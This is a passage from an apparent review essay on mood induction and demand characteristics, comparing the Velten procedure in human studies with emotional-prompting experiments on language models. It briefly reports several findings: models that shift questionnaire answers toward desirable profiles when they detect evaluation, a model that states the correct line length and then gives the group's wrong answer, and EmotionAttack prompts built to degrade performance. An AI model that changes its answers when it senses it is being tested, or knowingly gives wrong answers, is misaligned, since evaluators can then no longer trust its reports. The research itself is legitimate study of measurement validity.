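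All six models scored higher after anxious text than after neutral text, but only four scored higher after anxious text than with no text. On the four-point scale, GPT-3 went from 3.14 with no text to 3.09 after anxious text, and Falcon went from 3.21 to 3.16. Neither change was reliable. In these two models, the gap between the anxious and neutral conditions arose because neutral text lowered the score. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that both models' scores were already so high that anxious text could not raise them much. GPT-3 and Falcon were also the only two models without RLHF.

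The rises are harder to interpret as a mood because the researchers used a trait scale, which asks how often the respondent feels a certain way in general. Reading a hundred words about public speaking should not greatly change how often a person generally agonises over problems, although a bad mood can affect the answer. A large shift makes more sense if the model is answering as the anxious person in the passage, whose general habits the passage describes.

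The researchers measured the behavioural outcome with ambiguous questions, 30 in each of five categories: age, gender, nationality, social class and race or ethnicity. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The unbiased answer is that nobody can tell, and choosing either person counts as biased. The researchers also added texts about things that made the writer "a little", "moderately" or "very" anxious, for a total of 40 anxious texts.

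A logistic regression estimated how each factor changed the odds of a biased answer. Compared with no text, anxious text multiplied the odds by about 1.9 (coefficient 0.62) and neutral text by about 2.0 (coefficient 0.71). These figures exclude any extra bias that came with higher anxiety scores, because the regression held the score constant. The score had its own coefficient of 0.08 (p = 0.02). If the scores entered the regression as averages on the four-point scale, even a two-point rise would add only 0.16 to the 0.62 for anxious text. Most of the increase in bias therefore came from having any text before the question.

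Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that asking for a fact may have put the models in a context where they were expected to show knowledge. That could make "cannot be determined" a less likely answer, although it would not explain why the anxious texts had much the same effect. They also checked whether anxious text was simply making the answers more random. Since two of the three options count as biased, random changes would go towards bias about 67 per cent of the time. In every model except Claude-1, at least 80 per cent of the changes went towards bias, so the changes in those models were not just random.

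The evidence that more anxious texts cause more bias is also mixed. Bias rose with the anxiety score in four models but not in GPT-4 or Claude-1, which gave less than half as many biased answers as the others. OpenAI has acknowledged that the bias questions accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and the researchers suspect the same of Claude-1. Falcon, by contrast, gave biased answers to 95 per cent of the questions with no added text, which left almost no room for an increase.

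The texts differ in more than how anxious they are. Several of the "a little anxious" passages end with the writer coping, such as one on public speaking that adds, "But once I start speaking, gradually the anxiety subsides". Velten designed his statements to become steadily more extreme, whereas the levels here depended on how the models interpreted "a little" and "very". A difference in results between the levels could therefore reflect reassurance in the milder texts as well as anxiety in the stronger ones.

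### Ben-Zion and colleagues' trauma narratives

In *Assessing and Alleviating State Anxiety in Large Language Models* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 the state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a clinical questionnaire. The scale's 20 items ask how the respondent feels at the moment, so it suits a mood induction better than a trait scale.

GPT-4 answered the items with no text before them, after a traumatic narrative, or after a traumatic narrative followed by a relaxation text. *ChatGPT on the Couch?*, a UZH News release from the University of Zurich, lists the subjects of the five narratives as car accidents, natural disasters, interpersonal violence, military experiences and combat. The neutral text was a vacuum cleaner manual. The relaxation texts, which the researchers inserted into the chat history, included breathing exercises, exercises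 that direct attention to bodily sensations and one that ChatGPT had written.

When GPT-4 was given only the questionnaire items, its score was in the range that indicates no or low anxiety in people. Its score rose to the high-anxiety range after the traumatic narratives and fell between the two after relaxation. UZH News reports that the narratives "more than doubled" the measured anxiety and that the military and combat stories had the strongest effect. Twice the score does not mean twice the anxiety, because each item scores from 1 to 4 and a respondent with no anxiety still gets 20 points.

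The effect seems robust. Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and in all four the score rose after the trauma narratives and fell after the relaxation texts. Schulz and Scheuber did not reproduce the fall after the vacuum-cleaner manual that appeared in the published data.

Schulz and Scheuber also tested whether the result could be explained without an anxious state, by asking models to predict how a healthy adult who had read the texts would score. All the models said they did not know the study. The three from developers other than OpenAI correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, though not the score in each condition. If a model can work out the result from general knowledge about people, GPT-4 could have produced it from the same knowledge. The match between predictions and results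 does not rule out an anxious state, because a model that had one would give the same answers. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell more after relaxation than any model had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a starting point for examining the model's internals, not as evidence of an anxious state.

The relaxation result may also have little to do with relieving anxiety, since a text about calm breathing can lead to calmer answers even without any distress to relieve. In Wekenborg and colleagues' study, a mindfulness text lowered emotion ratings by more than half in models that had not received an emotional scenario.

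### EmotionPrompt and EmotionAttack

Two early projects that made emotional prompting well known tried to change how well models performed and did not measure mood. Li, Wang and colleagues introduced EmotionPrompt in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023). They wrote 11 sentences based on psychological theories of motivation and self-presentation, such as "This is very important to my career", and added one to the end of each task. They tested Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 45 tasks, and reported relative improvements of 8 per cent on the Instruction Induction tasks and 115 per cent on the BIG-Bench tasks.

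Both figures depend on using the best of the 11 sentences for each task, which a user would not know in advance. On Instruction Induction tasks without worked examples, the six models averaged 51.65 with the original prompts, 51.98 across all 11 emotional sentences, and 55.24 with the best sentence for each task. GPT-4's score fell from 80.75 to an average of 78.96 when the sentences were added. The sentences helped somewhat more when the prompt included worked examples, raising the six-model average from 47.97 to 50.02.

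The 115 per cent can be reconstructed from the paper's averages as the mean of two relative gains. Choosing the best sentences improved scores for human-written BIG-Bench prompts by 17 per cent and for automatically generated prompts by 213 per cent. The second gain is so large because the generated prompts started close to zero, rising from 2.39 to 7.47 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is expert performance.

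EmotionAttack was meant to make models perform worse. It began as a 2023 project and appeared in *The Good, The Bad, and Why* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers added sentences about negative events, such as "Your friend Bob is dead", or emotionally arousing scenes, such as "A baby is crying sadly". They reported that these sentences reduced the performance of Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by 10 per cent on language-understanding tasks and 12 per cent on reasoning tasks. In models that accept images, emotional pictures caused losses of 53 and 38 per cent.

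The losses do not show that a bad mood impaired the models. The attacks were not all unpleasant, since the pictures included happy scenes and one of the arousing sentences was "A girl is humming dreamily". Sentences and pictures unrelated to the task could also have distracted the models from it. The paper's researchers averaged the internal representations of their encouraging sentences and converted the result back into text, which produced a meaningless string of word fragments. Adding such strings to a prompt could also improve performance. The researchers compare this to dopamine in the brain, but a sceptic could take it as evidence that a prompt can improve a score without any emotional content.

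Later tests have given less support to the idea that emotional sentences reliably change performance. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found mostly small changes in accuracy. The early results also come from models that companies have long since replaced.

### Where the parallel breaks down

The story is still in the model's context when it answers the questionnaire, so each token it produces can depend directly on the story's wording. The equivalent with people would be to let participants reread the Velten cards before every answer. A high score would then be weak evidence that the mood had taken hold, because participants could choose answers to match the cards.

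A human mood can fade within minutes, but nothing in a model corresponds to this. The text in a model's context does not weaken with time, so an hour between the narrative and the questionnaire makes no difference if nothing else enters the conversation. More text in between might reduce the narrative's influence by competing with it, though UZH News notes that researchers do not yet know what happens in longer conversations.

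Emotional prompting does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, so deleting the emotional text ends its influence unless the model has already written something based on it. Schulz and Scheuber therefore distinguish "in-context" states, which disappear in a new conversation, from "lasting" states, which further training can produce. The effects that Coda-Forno's and Ben-Zion's teams found are in-context, so a relaxation text had no lasting state to treat in GPT-4. Researchers can still remove a text to test what effect it was having.

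Each new conversation also begins without any trace of the previous one, unless the system saves a summary or memory file and reads it back in. Researchers can therefore run the same model with and without the induction, and neither run affects the other. Psychologists cannot do this with people, because a person tested twice remembers the first test and may guess its purpose. But starting afresh also changes the measurement. Coda-Forno and colleagues submitted every questionnaire item in a separate prompt, so no prompt included a model's earlier answers. People complete the items in one sitting and may try to keep their answers consistent.

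Many chatbots also decline to rate how anxious they feel, replying that they are AI systems and have no emotions. Psychologists would say that a person who reads Velten's depressed statements and feels no sadder did not respond to the induction, but that person can still give a valid score on the scale. A model that denies having feelings rejects the premise of the scale, so its reply has no score. The denial may also reflect how developers trained the model to talk about itself, in which case it is not evidence of whether the induction worked.

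How researchers handle these refusals can change the result. Coda-Forno and colleagues limited the models to a single token of output, which left no room for an explanation, and discarded any answer that was not one of the listed options. Another researcher might count each refusal as the lowest score, 1. Suppose a model refuses half the items when it gets no story and answers the rest with a 2 out of 4, for an average of 1.5. If it then answers every item with a 2 after a vivid first-person story, its average rises to 2, although none of its actual answers became more anxious. Schulz and Scheuber recommend reporting refusals for each condition and recalculating the difference using only the items the model answered.

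## Did the Velten procedure change mood or produce compliance?

Many people report a lower mood after reading 60 gloomy statements about themselves. Psychologists disagreed for decades over whether to believe these reports. Velten built a test of compliance into his original experiment, and other researchers repeated the test with different control groups. Their results conflict, largely because the control groups received different instructions and knew different amounts about the induction.

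### Participants told to act the mood

Velten added groups that never went through the induction. He showed them five sample statements, either elated or depressed, and asked them to behave as they thought someone who had read all 60 would. Psychologists call such participants simulators. They get the cues without the treatment, so if their results match those of treated participants, the cues alone are enough to produce those results.

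Perrig and Perrig (1988), in *Mood and memory*, report that Velten's real elated and depressed groups differed on five of seven measures, while his simulated groups showed no significant differences. This seems to be limited evidence against compliance, because the simulators had seen only five statements and did not know how bleak the list became. They also had to estimate how other people would behave rather than act sad themselves. The result therefore rules out only the idea that brief exposure to the procedure is enough to reproduce its effects.

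In 1981 Buchwald, Strack and Coyne repeated the experiment with better-informed simulators. They gave the simulators a summary of the induction statements, put more stress on the instruction to simulate, and asked for honest answers to the final questions. This time, according to Perrig and Perrig, the induction and simulation groups did not differ in task performance. Buchwald and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out compliance as an explanation.

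Their result shows that people who know roughly what the statements say can reproduce the performance of those who went through the induction, but not that the people in the induction were acting. If someone fakes a limp well enough to fool a doctor, that is no evidence that the doctor's other patients are faking. Simulators are often convincing. Corneille and Lush describe hypnosis studies in which experimenters could not tell them from hypnotised participants.

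A match between simulators and treated participants is weak evidence of compliance. A mismatch is more informative, because if well-informed simulators fail to produce a response, something besides the cues probably caused it. Velten found a mismatch, but his simulators were not well informed.

### Polivy and Doyle's reversed expectation

Polivy and Doyle (1980) also used simulators, but told them that the experiment was about how well people could portray states they weren't feeling. The simulators acted elated or depressed throughout the session, while other participants went through the ordinary Velten procedure. Everyone completed the Multiple Affect Adjective Check List, which has scales for depression, anxiety and hostility. The elated and depressed Velten groups differed on all three scales. The two groups of simulators did too, and their differences tended to be larger, possibly because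 people exaggerate a mood when they act it.

Some groups in the study were falsely told, before reading Velten's statements, that such statements tend to produce the opposite emotion. Those who read depressed statements should then have reported feeling better if participants simply reported what the experimenter expected, and worse if the statements worked regardless of expectation. These groups showed no change in mood.

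One explanation is that the statements and the expectation had opposite effects that roughly cancelled out. That fits Polivy and Doyle's conclusion, as Walsh summarises it in a thesis on the procedure, that demand characteristics contributed to the reported changes but did not account for all of them. But the false information may also have changed what participants did. Velten's procedure depends on people trying to feel what they read, and someone who expects a gloomy sentence to be cheering has less reason to try to feel gloomy. If so, the reversed expectation weakened the induction itself, and the experiment cannot show how much of an ordinary participant's report is compliance.

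Polivy and Doyle also found that the two ordinary Velten groups did not differ on four tasks. Perrig and Perrig took this as a sign that the statements had produced little real emotion. The inference is uncertain, since a mild low mood might not affect those tasks. But the finding conflicts with Velten's own result that his groups differed on most of his measures.

### Memory effects without a mood

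Researchers who defend the procedure often point to effects that participants would find hard to fake. Selective memory seems to be one. In the mood-congruity effect, people learn material better when it matches their mood, whether happy or sad. A participant who wanted to look sad could easily mark a low number on a mood scale, but might not think to remember sad words such as "funeral".

Perrig and Perrig tested whether the effect requires a mood. They asked 26 psychology students in Basel to learn 25 positive, 25 negative and 25 neutral nouns. Written instructions told the students to behave as if they were extremely happy or extremely sad while they listened to the words, with no mood induction. The students then spent 12 minutes on reasoning problems before writing down every word they could remember.

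The students who acted sad recalled an average of 8.0 negative words and 6.5 positive ones. Those who acted happy recalled 7.2 positive and 6.1 negative, though this smaller difference could be due to chance. Only six of the 26 said their mood had really changed. Among the students who acted sad and named the effect, those who reported a changed mood showed about as much selective memory as those who did not.

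The 14 students who mentioned mood congruity when the researchers asked what the hypothesis was showed selective memory, and the other 12 did not. Among the 14, those who acted happy recalled 7.7 positive words and 5.1 negative ones, and those who acted sad showed the reverse pattern. This suggests that participants guessed the hypothesis and complied with it, but the question came after the recall test, so some of them may have worked out the hypothesis after noticing that they had written down mostly gloomy words.

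A second experiment with 40 students gave a stronger result. Students who acted happy during both learning and recall remembered, on average, 10.2 positive words and 5.7 negative ones. Those who acted sad throughout remembered 4.9 positive and 9.5 negative. When students switched moods before recall, the advantage for words that matched the first mood disappeared.

Perrig and Perrig proposed that people use their knowledge of moods to organise what they learn. Someone acting depressed who hears "cancer" may think of a relative's illness, and the association makes the word easier to remember later. Perrig and Perrig did not think that their students were deliberately confirming a hypothesis, since a quarter to a third of the words the students recalled went against the mood they were acting, and only one student in the first experiment admitted leaving out words she remembered.

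On this explanation, the instructions in Velten's procedure tell participants to get into a depressed mood, and they behave as they believe depressed people behave, perhaps without intending to help anyone. This differs from the problem Orne raised because participants don't have to work out what the experimenter hopes to find. Perrig and Perrig showed that selective memory can occur without the mood, but they had no induced-mood group to compare with their actors, so they didn't show that mood played no part in earlier experiments. They recommended that future studies include simulators and compare both simulators and induced participants with clinically depressed people.

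### Expecting a mood and trying to feel one

Another way to test for compliance is to keep the expectation of a mood but remove the emotional statements, as Snyder and White did in 1982. In one experiment, some participants went through the Velten procedure and then estimated how much time they had spent on various pleasant and unpleasant activities in the past week. The elated group reported more positive than negative activities, and the depressed group did the opposite. Before the induction began, other participants described recent events that might explain why it would affect them, and those expecting elation did not differ from those expecting depression. In another experiment, participants expected mood statements but received neutral ones, and again the expected mood made no difference.

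These results suggest that knowing which mood the experimenter intends is not enough to bias what people report about their week. But someone waiting for a procedure to make them sad has no reason to act sad yet. The participants who did receive statements were given none of the emotional content from which they could have learned how a sad person thinks.

Finegan and Seligman (1995), in *In defense of the Velten mood introduction procedure*, also asked participants to feel the mood. In their placebo induction, participants read Velten's neutral statements with an instruction to feel either good or bad. The two placebo groups did not differ from each other or from a group that read the neutral statements in the ordinary way. Differences in depression, anxiety and hostility appeared only when participants read Velten's emotional statements. After testing two alternative explanations in a follow-up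 study, Finegan and Seligman concluded that the procedure's effects on mood were genuine.

The placebo groups provide the best evidence in the dispute against simple compliance. The experimenter asked them for opposite moods, so their reports should have differed if participants reported whatever mood was requested. The instruction alone was evidently not enough to produce that difference.

The placebo removes more than the emotional statements' possible effect on mood, though. Those statements also make the request more believable and show participants what the requested mood is like. A person asked to feel miserable while reading plain facts may reasonably decide that the material isn't supposed to work, and answer accordingly. Finegan and Seligman's result therefore doesn't rule out that people comply when the material makes compliance seem appropriate.

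The result also seems to conflict with the online study by Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues, in which closing one's eyes and trying to enter a mood worked as well as reading Velten statements. But those participants also had an emotional film clip and matching music, whereas Finegan and Seligman's placebo groups had only neutral sentences.

### Whether participants have to believe the statements

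If Velten's procedure works by changing what people think about themselves, statements they can believe should have more effect than statements they find absurd. We would not expect this difference from compliance alone, because an absurd statement can signal the expected mood just as clearly.

Walsh asked 62 students to rate how believable they found Velten's statements, then selected the 20 most believable and 20 least believable from each emotional list. Another 85 students each read one of these four sets or a neutral set. Students in all five conditions attended the same sessions and received the same instructions, so the experimenter's manner could not favour one condition.

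Both sets of depressive statements lowered reported mood. Vigour, for example, fell by 5.9 points after the believable statements and 5.7 after the unbelievable ones, but barely changed in the neutral group. Across the mood scales, the believable statements did not consistently lower mood more than the unbelievable ones. None of the sets affected how fast students copied symbols or wrote numbers backwards from 100. Walsh considered the pattern consistent with demand characteristics.

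With about 17 people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Happiness ratings on a 100-millimetre scale fell by 21 points after the believable depressed statements and by only 7 after the unbelievable ones, yet the difference was not significant. On a combined scale of negative feelings, the unbelievable statements seemed to have more effect. The neutral group was also a poor comparison because it started out much more depressed than the others, averaging 15.6 on the depression scale against their 5 or 6.

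The instructions may also have made believability less important. Walsh told students to try to feel as someone who believed each statement would feel, which they could do even with a sentence they found ridiculous. Walsh's students might also have disagreed with the earlier students about which sentences were ridiculous, since a remark about money or friends fits some people's lives and not others.

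The lack of an effect on writing speed is similarly hard to interpret. Walsh notes that Natale found slower writing after depressed statements, but Natale used the complete lists and compared people with their own earlier speed. Several studies that compared separate groups found no effect, and 20 statements may have been too few to produce one.

### What the compliance explanation assumes

Defenders of the Velten procedure have also questioned the psychology behind the demand explanation. To produce the predicted results deliberately, participants would have to disbelieve the experimenter's cover story, look for clues to the real purpose, and interpret those clues correctly. They would also have to want to confirm the hypothesis, either to help science or to make their participation feel worthwhile. The defenders argued that there was little evidence for many of these assumptions.

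The objection is stronger for some outcomes than others. Participants in a Velten study can tell which mood the experimenter wants without seeing through a cover story. Walsh told students in the instructions that researchers used the statements to "artificially induce different mood states", and that the exercise tested "whether a person can talk themselves into a mood". Such participants can report the expected mood on the mood scale simply because they want to comply, or because they feel that reporting no change would mean failing the task.

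Deliberate compliance is less plausible for a behavioural outcome such as writing speed. Participants would have to guess that the experimenter was timing them because depressed people write more slowly, and then slow down by a believable amount. Clark's point about measures that are hard to fake therefore has some force, but only against deliberate faking. On Perrig and Perrig's account, a participant who is acting sad might write slowly because they imagine sad people do, without considering the hypothesis.

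The defenders also stressed that people who can imitate a reaction when asked will not necessarily do so unasked. This point weakens the conclusions that others drew from simulators, but it doesn't prove that Velten's participants were sincere. Across 46 experiments conducted by 1986, findings on how well the procedure worked and how much demand characteristics contributed were inconsistent and equivocal.

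### Recent tests of mood ratings

Moulds and colleagues (2023) took up the same problem with pictures in *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures*. Participants saw positive, negative or neutral images accompanied by suitable music or sounds. Half had to appraise each image actively, while the others just looked. Both groups saw the same images, so they had the same clues to the intended mood. The researchers reasoned that if the ratings only reflected those clues, appraisal should make no difference.

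Ratings followed the intended mood in both groups, but the gap between positive and negative moods was significantly smaller among those who appraised the images. Moulds and colleagues concluded that mood ratings are not entirely a matter of response bias. However, the effect of appraisal does not show how much of the remaining gap is genuine. Appraising images may also have kept participants too busy to think about what the experimenter wanted, in which case the two groups did not face equal demand.

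Software that reads facial expressions detected no effect of the induction. The researchers attributed this to the lack of a universal facial sign of emotion, and concluded that self-report is the best way to check an induction. Self-report may well be the best check available, but the facial measure did not independently support the ratings. The null result is compatible with a mild mood that people don't show on their faces, and also with no change in mood.

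Wenzel and colleagues argue that a measure such as a mood rating is open to demand effects when it comes immediately after an induction that seems related to it. Many manipulation checks fit this description. However, Woodley and colleagues object that Wenzel's manipulation did not change what participants believed about the hypothesis. If two groups hold the same beliefs, a difference in their answers is poor evidence that one group was acting on a better guess about the hypothesis.

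The objection assumes that researchers can measure those beliefs accurately. Corneille and Lush explain why this is difficult. A vague question about the study's purpose may miss what participants know, while a precise one may give them an idea they did not have. Some people also hide what they know, as Nichols and Maner's participants apparently did. Wenzel's warning about closely related measures is still sensible, but the experiment did not show that participants' guesses about the hypothesis cause the problem.

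### The size of demand effects

If researchers know how much demand characteristics affect answers in general, they can ask whether the effect is large enough to explain a mood induction. The average that Coles and colleagues calculated in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, 0.21 standard deviations, is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.31. But the effects themselves varied with a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them. Together these give

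√(0.28² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.33,

so a new effect could easily fall two-thirds of a standard deviation above or below the average. Demand can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

Woodley and colleagues report that demand effects in this meta-analysis were smaller online than in person. In their own three online experiments, demand cues changed people's beliefs about the hypothesis but hardly affected their answers. On average, cues to increase a response raised it by 0.07 standard deviations and cues to decrease it lowered it by 0.05, though both effects could be due to chance.

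Woodley and colleagues got a null result in the money-sharing game, although they chose it because earlier research had found demand effects there. They reused de Quidt and colleagues' materials, with which a similar cue had raised giving by 0.26 standard deviations. The new estimate was 0.13, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 0.31, so the two studies do not clearly contradict each other.

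Political scientists have found much the same in surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally. Some read a version that emphasised the group's right to free speech, and everyone then answered questions about the rally. Mummolo and Peterson gave randomly chosen respondents information about what the researchers were testing. In some experiments they gave only a hint, while in others they stated the hypothesis or told different groups to expect opposite results.

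Knowing the purpose did not change the treatment effects. Mummolo and Peterson also offered some respondents money to answer as the researchers expected. This occasionally made a detectable difference, but not on average across the experiments. Even with an incentive, respondents apparently had limited ability to produce the expected result. That is understandable in a survey where each person sees only one version of an article and has to imagine what others are reading. A Velten participant has an easier task, because "feel depressed" already specifies the right answer.

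### Comparing demand with induction effects

Joseph and colleagues found an average induction effect of 1.32 standard deviations, about six times the average demand effect of 0.21. Even the top of the likely range for a new demand effect, 0.89, is well below 1.32. Based on these figures, compliance seems unlikely to produce most of the reported change in mood.

But the comparison is only suggestive, partly because the two figures measure different things. Coles and colleagues combined studies that varied what participants knew about the hypothesis. If participants in the control groups could already guess it, the 0.21 measures the effect of telling people more and excludes the effect of what they had guessed. In a Velten study, the statements make the expected mood obvious to participants. Also stating the hypothesis might then change very little, even if most of the mood reports were compliance.

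The kind of request matters too. The cues in Woodley's experiments stated what researchers expected, whereas Velten-style instructions ask participants to produce the mood. De Quidt and colleagues came closer to this by telling people they would be doing the researchers a favour if they responded in a certain way. This shifted behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations, depending on the game. The top of that range is not far below the average effect of mood inductions. But Winichakul and colleagues found small and inconsistent effects when they used the same kind of request in other economic tasks.

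Few of these tasks resemble a mood scale. Participants can report feeling sadder without giving anything up, which isn't true of donating more money. Some Velten studies also compare an elated group with a depressed one, so compliance can push their ratings in opposite directions. If demand shifted each group's ratings by 0.21 standard deviations, it would add about 0.42 standard deviations to the difference between them.

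Polivy and Doyle's simulators gave ratings that differed by at least as much as those of people who had gone through the real induction, so people can produce the full effect when an experimenter openly asks them to act. The small average effects in other fields suggest that participants rarely go that far unless asked, but Velten's instructions fall somewhere between hinting at the hypothesis and inviting participants to act.

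### When complying produces the mood

Corneille and Lush argue that demand characteristics can produce genuine experiences, although researchers on both sides of the dispute have tended to treat compliance and real mood as alternatives. Orne and Scheibe had already allowed for genuine experiences in 1964, when they wrote that social cues could probably determine "the subject's actual experience in the situation". Orne later defined demand characteristics broadly enough to include cues that influence patients in therapy, where the therapist may want the patient's feelings to change.

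If one participant fakes sadness and another thinks about a dead friend until the sadness is real, both have responded to demand characteristics, and their ratings may be identical. But only the second participant's behavior can show how sadness affects memory or decisions.

Perrig and Perrig cite earlier work in which many people who simulated or role-played a mood reported that their own mood had changed. Simulators may therefore not be a mood-free comparison group. Buchwald and colleagues found no difference between simulators and participants who underwent the induction. The two groups may have been equally insincere, or acting depressed may have made the simulators somewhat depressed too.

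How the mood arose mattered to Velten, because participants who become sad from trying hard to please an experimenter provide little support for the cognitive theory behind his procedure. It matters less to a psychologist who only needs sad participants to study their memory, as long as the sadness is real and lasts through the memory test.

Removing demand characteristics from a Velten study may also reduce the actual change in mood. Participants who don't know what they are supposed to feel cannot try to feel it, and trying may be part of how the procedure works.

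## Demand characteristics when the participant is a language model

Velten's instructions work on people partly because people are willing to try. A language model trained to follow instructions can comply without wanting to help the researcher or working out what the study is about. Orne's "good subject" therefore has no clear counterpart in a model, but the cues he called demand characteristics do have one.

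In some human experiments, researchers can separate those cues from the treatment. Orne and Scheibe left out the sensory deprivation and kept the panic button. Researchers can't separate the two as cleanly in an emotional prompt, because the distressing story is both the treatment and the clearest cue to the expected answer.

Orne worried about campus rumours that told participants about a study in advance, and models can have similar prior knowledge. Bose (2026) points out in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* that models' training text includes detailed descriptions of classic psychology experiments and their expected results. A model may even have trained on the published paper, which is a more detailed source than the friend a student may have heard from.

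### Four routes from the prompt to the answer

Suppose a model receives a first-person account of a car accident, then an anxiety questionnaire, and then an unrelated task, such as estimating a fair price for a used bicycle. At least four processes could change its answers.

The model may infer the narrator's mood from the text and report it. Onysk and Huys's models did much the same when they filled in depression questionnaires from other people's written answers. If so, the score should match the mood in the text, and the effect should shrink if the questionnaire makes clear that its questions are about the model, not the narrator. The bicycle estimate should stay the same, since there are no bicycles in the story.

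The story could also work as an implied instruction, since someone who puts an account of an accident before an anxiety scale presumably wants an anxious answer. In that case, the score should depend on what the prompt's writer seems to want, and a hypothesis cue (a sentence stating the result the researchers expect) should move the score even when the story stays the same. The bicycle estimate should change only if the prompt hints at a higher or lower price.

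On the role-play account, the model answers as the frightened narrator would. This could also change the bicycle estimate, because a frightened character might be cautious about money. Perrig and Perrig's students remembered more gloomy words when they merely acted sad, so an effect on a separate task does not rule out acting. If the model is portraying a character, the effects should follow common beliefs about how anxious people behave, even where those beliefs are wrong. They should also stop when the prompt ends the role.

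Finally, the story may cause a general change inside the model that works like a mood. This change would also affect unrelated tasks, but its effects need not match what people believe about anxiety, and they should appear even when the task gives the model no character to play. Producing the same internal change without emotional text should have the same effects.

Internal activity that tracks an emotion does not show that a language model is in anything like a mood, because recognizing a mood in a text, following an instruction or portraying a character could also produce it. To tell these processes apart, researchers need control conditions that vary the story, the request and the role separately.

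### When the prompt names the experiment

Bose tested how much a model's answers depend on being told which experiment it is in. One experiment was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and about a third go along with the group. In the version for models, five scripted participants wrote the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model responded. Some prompts described a replication of the Asch experiment, while others presented the same judgement as a routine group task.

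OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed in the routine version. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed in 83.3 per cent of the trials in which the group was wrong. Its responses stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer, so it had not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

The participants in Woodley and colleagues' experiments also learned what the researchers expected, but their answers barely changed. The comparison with gpt-oss-120B is loose because "Asch conformity experiment" does more than state a hypothesis: it names a famous result, which a model could take as a request to reproduce that result. Bose acknowledges this possibility and suggests mislabeling the task, such as calling a conformity task a study of something else. If the answers then fit the label rather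 than the task, the label is working as an instruction.

The prompt named the experiment, so the results do not show that models recognise an experiment by themselves. The routine version used the textbook line task, and the models still ignored the group. Either they did not recognise the set-up, or recognising it did not affect their answers.

Naming the study had a similar effect on framing, the tendency to prefer a sure outcome when a choice is about gains and a gamble when it is about losses. Gpt-oss-120B nearly always picked the sure option without the name, but with it the model did so 99.4 per cent of the time for gains and 37.5 per cent for losses. The model showed essentially no sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, whether or not the study was named, so naming a study does not always produce the textbook finding.

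Bose also added personality descriptions to some prompts. When the prompt named the Asch experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 per cent of the line trials. The rate fell to 3.8 per cent when Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols. A general tendency to agree with others should have survived that change better, so the model may have been reproducing a familiar experiment. (It also made more mistakes on the symbols when it answered alone, which complicates the comparison.)

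The personality sentence is hard to tell apart from an instruction, since telling a model that it "values group harmony highly" more or less tells it to agree. Emotional prompts have the same problem when the mood implies the behaviour. If a researcher tells a model that it is anxious and then offers it a gamble, the model may choose cautiously just because that is a sensible way to interpret the prompt.

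### Socially desirable answers

People often answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, and models can do this too. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play 50 invented characters, each with a known profile on the Big Five personality traits. The models completed a personality questionnaire once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make the best possible impression.

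When the models rated each statement separately, the instruction to impress shifted every trait in the desirable direction in every model, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. When the models instead chose the more accurate statement from each of 30 pairs, made from the same 60 statements and matched to be about equally desirable, only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired version was somewhat worse at recovering the characters' true profiles, perhaps partly because it collected half as many answers.

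These models were asked to fake their answers, so the study shows how easily they can distort an ordinary rating scale but doesn't measure how often they do so unasked. For evidence of unprompted distortion, Okada and colleagues cite Salecha and colleagues, who found that models detect when a questionnaire is being used to evaluate them and shift towards desirable personality profiles.

Low neuroticism is considered desirable, so a chatbot's low anxiety score before any emotional text may partly reflect a tendency to give a good impression. If an anxious first-person story then leads the model to answer as the narrator, the score will rise because the model is no longer describing itself as it usually does. Some of the difference that researchers attribute to the story would then come from an artificially low baseline.

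### Questions that presuppose a feeling

The wording of a question can also suggest that the model has feelings to report. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) examines this problem in a study by Ren and colleagues, who wanted to measure how pleasant or unpleasant different conversations were for 56 models. They put two transcripts in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, then asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" The model was told to answer only "A" or "B".

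The question assumes that at least one of the conversations affected how the model felt, and the format gives the model no way to disagree. Williams suggests that the question could lead a model to play a subject with feelings during the exchange, and compares this to demand characteristics in psychology. Ren and colleagues also asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7 after a single conversation. That scale had a midpoint, "neither happy nor unhappy", but the question still asked how happy the experience had made the model feel. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47.

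The models' choices were consistent enough for Ren and colleagues to place the conversations on a single scale, and larger models were more consistent. This does not show that the conversations made the models happy or sad, because a model could rank them just as consistently by judging which would please a helpful assistant.

Two of Ren and colleagues' results depend less on the question. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The probes predicted the models' preferences with 82.9 per cent accuracy, close to the 84.6 per cent of a statistical model fitted directly to the choices. The relevant information was present before the question about happiness, so the question did not create it. A model may still represent a conversation as unpleasant without being in an unpleasant state.

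In the other experiment, models could end a conversation by calling a tool. They tended to do so more often in conversations they reported as making them less happy, although the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that training could explain this. A model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might both end conversations about them and describe those conversations as sad.

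### A temporary role or a trained persona

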